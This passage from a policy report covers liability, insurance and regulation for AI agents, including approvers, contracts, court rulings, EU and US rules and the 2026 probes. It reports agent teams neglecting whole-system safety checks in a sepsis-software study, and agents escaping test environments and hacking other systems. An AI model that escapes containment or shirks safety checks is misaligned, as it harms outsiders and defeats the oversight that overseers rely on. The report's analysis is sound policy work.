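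The code also requires developers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor who can't run the agent or read its logs has to rely on the builders' account of it.

The people who build the agent shouldn't approve it. US bank regulators call the approver's job "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies in April 2026, calls for reviewers with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get it changed. It adds that good validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the organisation is structured. A small retailer therefore doesn't need a separate department. A finance manager who understands the tests and gains nothing from the launch may be enough.

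Standing is the hardest of these to secure. If the approver can only advise, a determined executive can ignore the advice without anyone noticing. The retailer could let the risk manager block a launch and allow only the chief executive to overrule them, in writing and with reasons. A bad launch could still go ahead, but it would be clear who approved it.

#### Recording what was accepted

A useful record of accepted risk is specific enough that events could prove it wrong. A later reader would learn almost nothing from "Residual risk: low". The retailer might instead write that the head of customer service accepts a possible loss of $10,000 in an hour from an agent stuck in a loop, because staff have tested the payment cap. The acceptance would end when the model changes or after six months.

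Cuneo and colleagues also have the organisation record, for each missing safeguard, the unmet requirement, who is responsible for it, what evidence would show it has been met and how the gap affects the launch. They treat technical readiness, legal permission and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk as separate conditions, and meeting one doesn't mean the others are met. In their example, a fictional bank approves the engineering and testing of its payment assistant but not yet its use.

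Such records could help anyone who sues, as lawyers may point out, because a retailer that listed a failure in advance can hardly call it unforeseeable. But a retailer with no records will struggle to show that it took care, and its staff won't know which risks they are meant to watch. The better protection is to fix or limit the serious risks on the list.

#### When everyone has a part and nobody has the whole

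Every team can do its job and still leave no one responsible for the whole system. For an AI agent that issues refunds, engineers might test the payment function, customer service might check the messages, and security staff might review the agent's access to records. If each team assumes that another has tested a complete request, from the customer's complaint to the bank payment, no one will have tested it. Warning signs include approvals by a department rather than a named person, risks with no assigned owner, and reports in which every part passes but no test covers the whole system.

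Groups of AI agents can fail in much the same way. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep average costs below $1,000 a patient, but the researchers had deliberately set targets that no solution could meet together. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

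With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for software from teams of agents than for software from a single agent. The drop was about 35 points for two other recent models but only 1 and 5 points for two weaker ones. Agents in teams were less likely to check the combined system for safety failures, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as someone else's.

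Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. AI agents aren't employees, so these results only suggest what might happen in human organisations. But for a retailer that uses several agents together, they are direct evidence that testing each agent alone isn't enough.

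### How organisations pass losses to each other

Most retailers would buy the refund agent or its underlying model from a supplier. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees of $100,000, the supplier would pay at most 5% of a $2 million leak. The supplier may be the only party able to fix a weakness in the model, which makes it best placed to do some of the testing, but the cap gives it little reason to do so.

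If the supplier had to pay for every failure, the retailer would have less reason to be careful in deciding which records the agent can open and how much it can pay. A sensible contract assigns each kind of failure to whichever party can prevent it more cheaply. The supplier could answer for changing the model without notice or hiding a known flaw, and the retailer for giving the agent excessive permissions or failing to cap its payments. The retailer should also ask the supplier for its test results and for notice of incidents within days.

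A supplier with enough bargaining power can refuse liability for its agent's failures. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent. A client that accepts such terms has to do its own testing or limit how much the agent can lose.

#### "The chatbot did it"

A contract with a supplier doesn't settle what the retailer owes its customers. The best-known ruling on this also concerns a refund. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. But another page on the airline's website said the reduction wasn't available after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

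In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, said the airline was in effect suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

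The tribunal decided the case on negligence, finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had given no information about what kind of system the chatbot was. Under a negligence rule, records of testing have legal value because they are evidence of care. Air Canada might still have lost with good records, but it could have used them to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

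The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. An agent that wrongly refuses a refund has made a decision, so the retailer would find it even harder to deny responsibility. The damages were also far too small to change an airline's testing budget. If 1,000 customers had relied on the same wrong answer and all of them had brought claims, the damages would have been about C$650,000.

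Under California law, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or present evidence that another company was at fault.

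Because the California law doesn't make a deployer liable for every mistake an agent makes, disputes focus on what the companies knew and did beforehand rather than on what the agent did. The most important evidence is therefore their records of testing and of the risks they accepted.

#### The EU's product liability rules

From December 9, 2026, the EU's revised product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the cutoff one day earlier, so the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8. Older products stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026), so a developer that keeps updating an older agent can't assume the old rules will always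 apply.

Under this directive, a harmed person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Good tests help prevent defects, but they don't excuse the developer for a defect that gets through. The developer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, so poor records are a risk here too.

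Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a maker can be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update for as long as it controls the software. This rule suits AI systems better than one based only on the product's condition on the day of sale.

The directive deals with damage to people, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains, and ActuIA points out that it doesn't cover purely financial losses caused by an agent. A customer wrongly refused a refund by an agent couldn't claim under it, nor could a business like PocketOS that lost its data. The directive matters much more when a household robot or driverless car injures someone.

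National governments also have to turn the directive into law. Januschewsky reported on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

A separate EU proposal on AI liability would have made it easier to sue over harm that product law does not cover, but the Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents, including harm during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over reviving the proposal.

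### What insurance does to the incentive

Insurance can weaken or strengthen the case for testing, depending on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose the retailer is fully liable for the leak and insures against it. If the premium is the same whether or not the retailer tests, the retailer gains nothing from preventing a leak, and the payback time for extra testing returns to 250 days. If the insurer accepts the test results and cuts the premium by the $100,000 a year that testing saves, the payback time is 142 days again.

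To set prices in that way, insurers need a standard to check agents against and enough past claims to know which tests predict losses. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, has published a standard for agents called AIUC-1 that links insurance to an independent audit. This is promising because the insurer loses money if the audit is too lenient. But nobody yet has many years of claims data on agents, so insurers will set early prices largely by judgement.

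Other insurers are avoiding the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI harms from general business cover. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard policies leave significant gaps. The growth figure is less alarming than it sounds because there were very few generative AI systems to sue over in 2021.

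If the retailer's insurance excludes losses caused by an AI agent, the retailer bears those losses itself, which should encourage testing if it can afford to pay for them. If it can't, its customers bear them. Before deciding how much risk to accept, a deployer should therefore check whether a policy written for clerks' mistakes also covers an agent's.

### Three legal minimums

Under liability rules, an organisation decides how much to test. Some laws and official guidance, however, describe the evidence it should have before it uses a system.

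| | Evidence before use | Who checks it | Changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Risk management, tests against thresholds set in advance, technical records, provision for human oversight | Usually the developer itself | Developers can make changes they planned and assessed at the start; other substantial changes need a new assessment |
| US medical devices | For most higher-risk devices, evidence of safety and effectiveness, or of equivalence to a device already on sale | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Developers can make changes in an authorised plan; other significant changes need a new submission |
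| US bank guidance on models | Validation, generally before first use | The bank's own reviewers, whose work examiners may inspect | Continued monitoring, and more analysis before new uses |

#### The EU AI Act

The Act's high-risk category includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or screens job applicants. A refund agent would probably fall outside it. Developers of high-risk systems must test them against measures and thresholds defined beforehand. This is essentially a legal acceptance criterion, although the developer chooses the threshold. After launch, the developer must monitor the system and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Deployers also have duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee the system.

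Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An organisation planning a launch needs to confirm which date applies, but it would be unwise to design a system that couldn't meet the duties later.

The Act's main weakness is that developers check their own work against their own thresholds, which gives them the same conflict of interest as a driverless-car company that writes its own safety case. Regulators can ask for the records afterwards, so the Act partly governs what a developer must be able to prove later.

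#### Medical devices and planned changes

The FDA asks for the most assurance before use, and its rules also contain the best answer to the problem that AI products keep changing. Under a **predetermined change control plan**, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and how they could affect patients. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. In 2022 Congress explicitly authorised the agency to accept such plans, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

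For example, the maker of a sepsis alarm might plan to retrain it each year on new hospital records and release the new version only if it catches at least 90% of cases in a fixed test. A version that passes would not need a new submission, but using the alarm on children would need one if the plan covered only adults.

The retailer's plan for retesting its agent after each kind of change works in much the same way, except that no regulator is involved. The method works less well when a supplier replaces a general-purpose model, because nobody can describe in advance everything the new model will do differently.

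#### Banks

US banks have long had detailed guidance on validating models, but on April 17, 2026, regulators replaced it with looser joint guidance that excludes agents. Under the new guidance, validation generally comes before a model's first use. A bank that urgently needs a model sooner should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. Many deployers of agents also accept less evidence in exchange for tighter restrictions, but the regulators present this as an exception.

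The guidance calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and puts both outside its scope. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says banks won't face supervisory criticism for not following the guidance. Regulators can still act on legal violations and unsafe practices. So banks get more detailed official advice on a conventional formula that estimates loan losses than on an agent that can move money.

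In November, OCC (2026) partly filled that gap with a framework for its examiners, which calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. It suggests classifying a system by its potential consequences, the authority the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments could therefore rank above an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This ranking is right for the same reasons that a single autonomy score misleads.

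The framework is cautiously worded, however, and states that a bank's controls "could increase" with the consequences of failure. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no enforceable requirements. Banks will still pay attention to what examiners ask, but nothing in the framework prohibits a bank from launching an agent on little evidence.

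*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that an umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, has also published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to cover AI agents.

### The investigations of 2026

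Regulators have begun to ask whether the largest AI developers broke existing law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

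The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which doesn't require a special AI law. That power works best when a company has promised more safety than it delivered. But it could encourage companies to publish less about their safeguards, since they would then make fewer statements that could prove deceptive. The FTC could reduce that incentive by also treating weak safeguards as unfair when they cause serious harm that consumers couldn't avoid.

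The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on December 4. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

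Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The argument has some basis, since the Act excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it reaches the market.

But that exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to deal with serious risks that arise from development. The companies can argue that their tests weren't legally real-world tests because they meant them to stay in isolated environments. Courts may have to decide whether the exclusion still applies when a test escapes its environment.

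Whatever the Act means, a broad exemption would be bad policy. If an agent breaks into an organisation's computers, the harm is the same whether the developer was testing the agent or selling it. The new product liability directive probably wouldn't help victims either if the product was not yet on the market, which would leave them with ordinary negligence claims.

### Paying afterwards or proving safety first

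The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when the company understands the risk better than a regulator does, can afford to pay damages, and is likely to face a claim. Regulation works better when those conditions fail. The cost of administering each approach also matters. The right balance between liability and regulation therefore differs from one autonomous system to another.

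Liability is mostly enough for the refund agent, because the retailer knows its own returns better than any official could and already loses money on wrong payments. Wrong refusals are the exception, because so few customers pursue a claim. Officials could address these by checking a sample of refusals and setting a penalty well above the refunds withheld, which would cost less than approving every shop's agent before launch.

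A loan agent needs more evidence before deployment, because an applicant it wrongly turns down may never find out, and the bank may then never face a claim. A regulator can compare thousands of decisions and find a pattern that no single applicant could see. Current US bank guidance is therefore weakest in cases like this, where liability is also weak.

**Driverless cars** are a closer case. Crashes are usually visible, and a company such as Waymo's parent can pay for the damage. Nolte and colleagues contrast European rules, which require approval before sale, with self-certification in the United States. They note that approval has a reputation for slowing innovation and needs regulators who understand the technology well enough to write workable rules.

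Compensation is a poor remedy for a death, and the robotaxi recalls of 2025 and 2026 involved rare situations that a regulator could have listed. It would probably be better to require companies to pass tests of those situations, and leave ordinary crashes mainly to liability, than to rely on testing or liability alone.

Requiring approval before deployment is easier to defend for medical systems. Patients can't judge the software, and a wrong decision may look like the natural course of an illness, so many victims would never know to sue. But FDA review can delay patients' access to a useful device, which is a good reason to allow planned changes without repeating the whole review.

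The case for proof of safety before deployment is strongest for the most capable general-purpose models, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of harm, it could pay at most a tenth of the cost, so it would have far less financial incentive to prevent that harm than the full damage would justify. Insurance wouldn't cover the remaining $4.5 trillion.

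Approval of these models has its own problems. Regulators know less about a new model than its developer does, and by the time they have written a test, it may be too easy for the next model. Developers could also use an approval as an excuse, so it shouldn't protect them from liability for risks they knew about and didn't disclose. Because agents have already harmed outsiders before release, approval would have to come before a developer gives a new model access to the internet or to the developer's own live systems.
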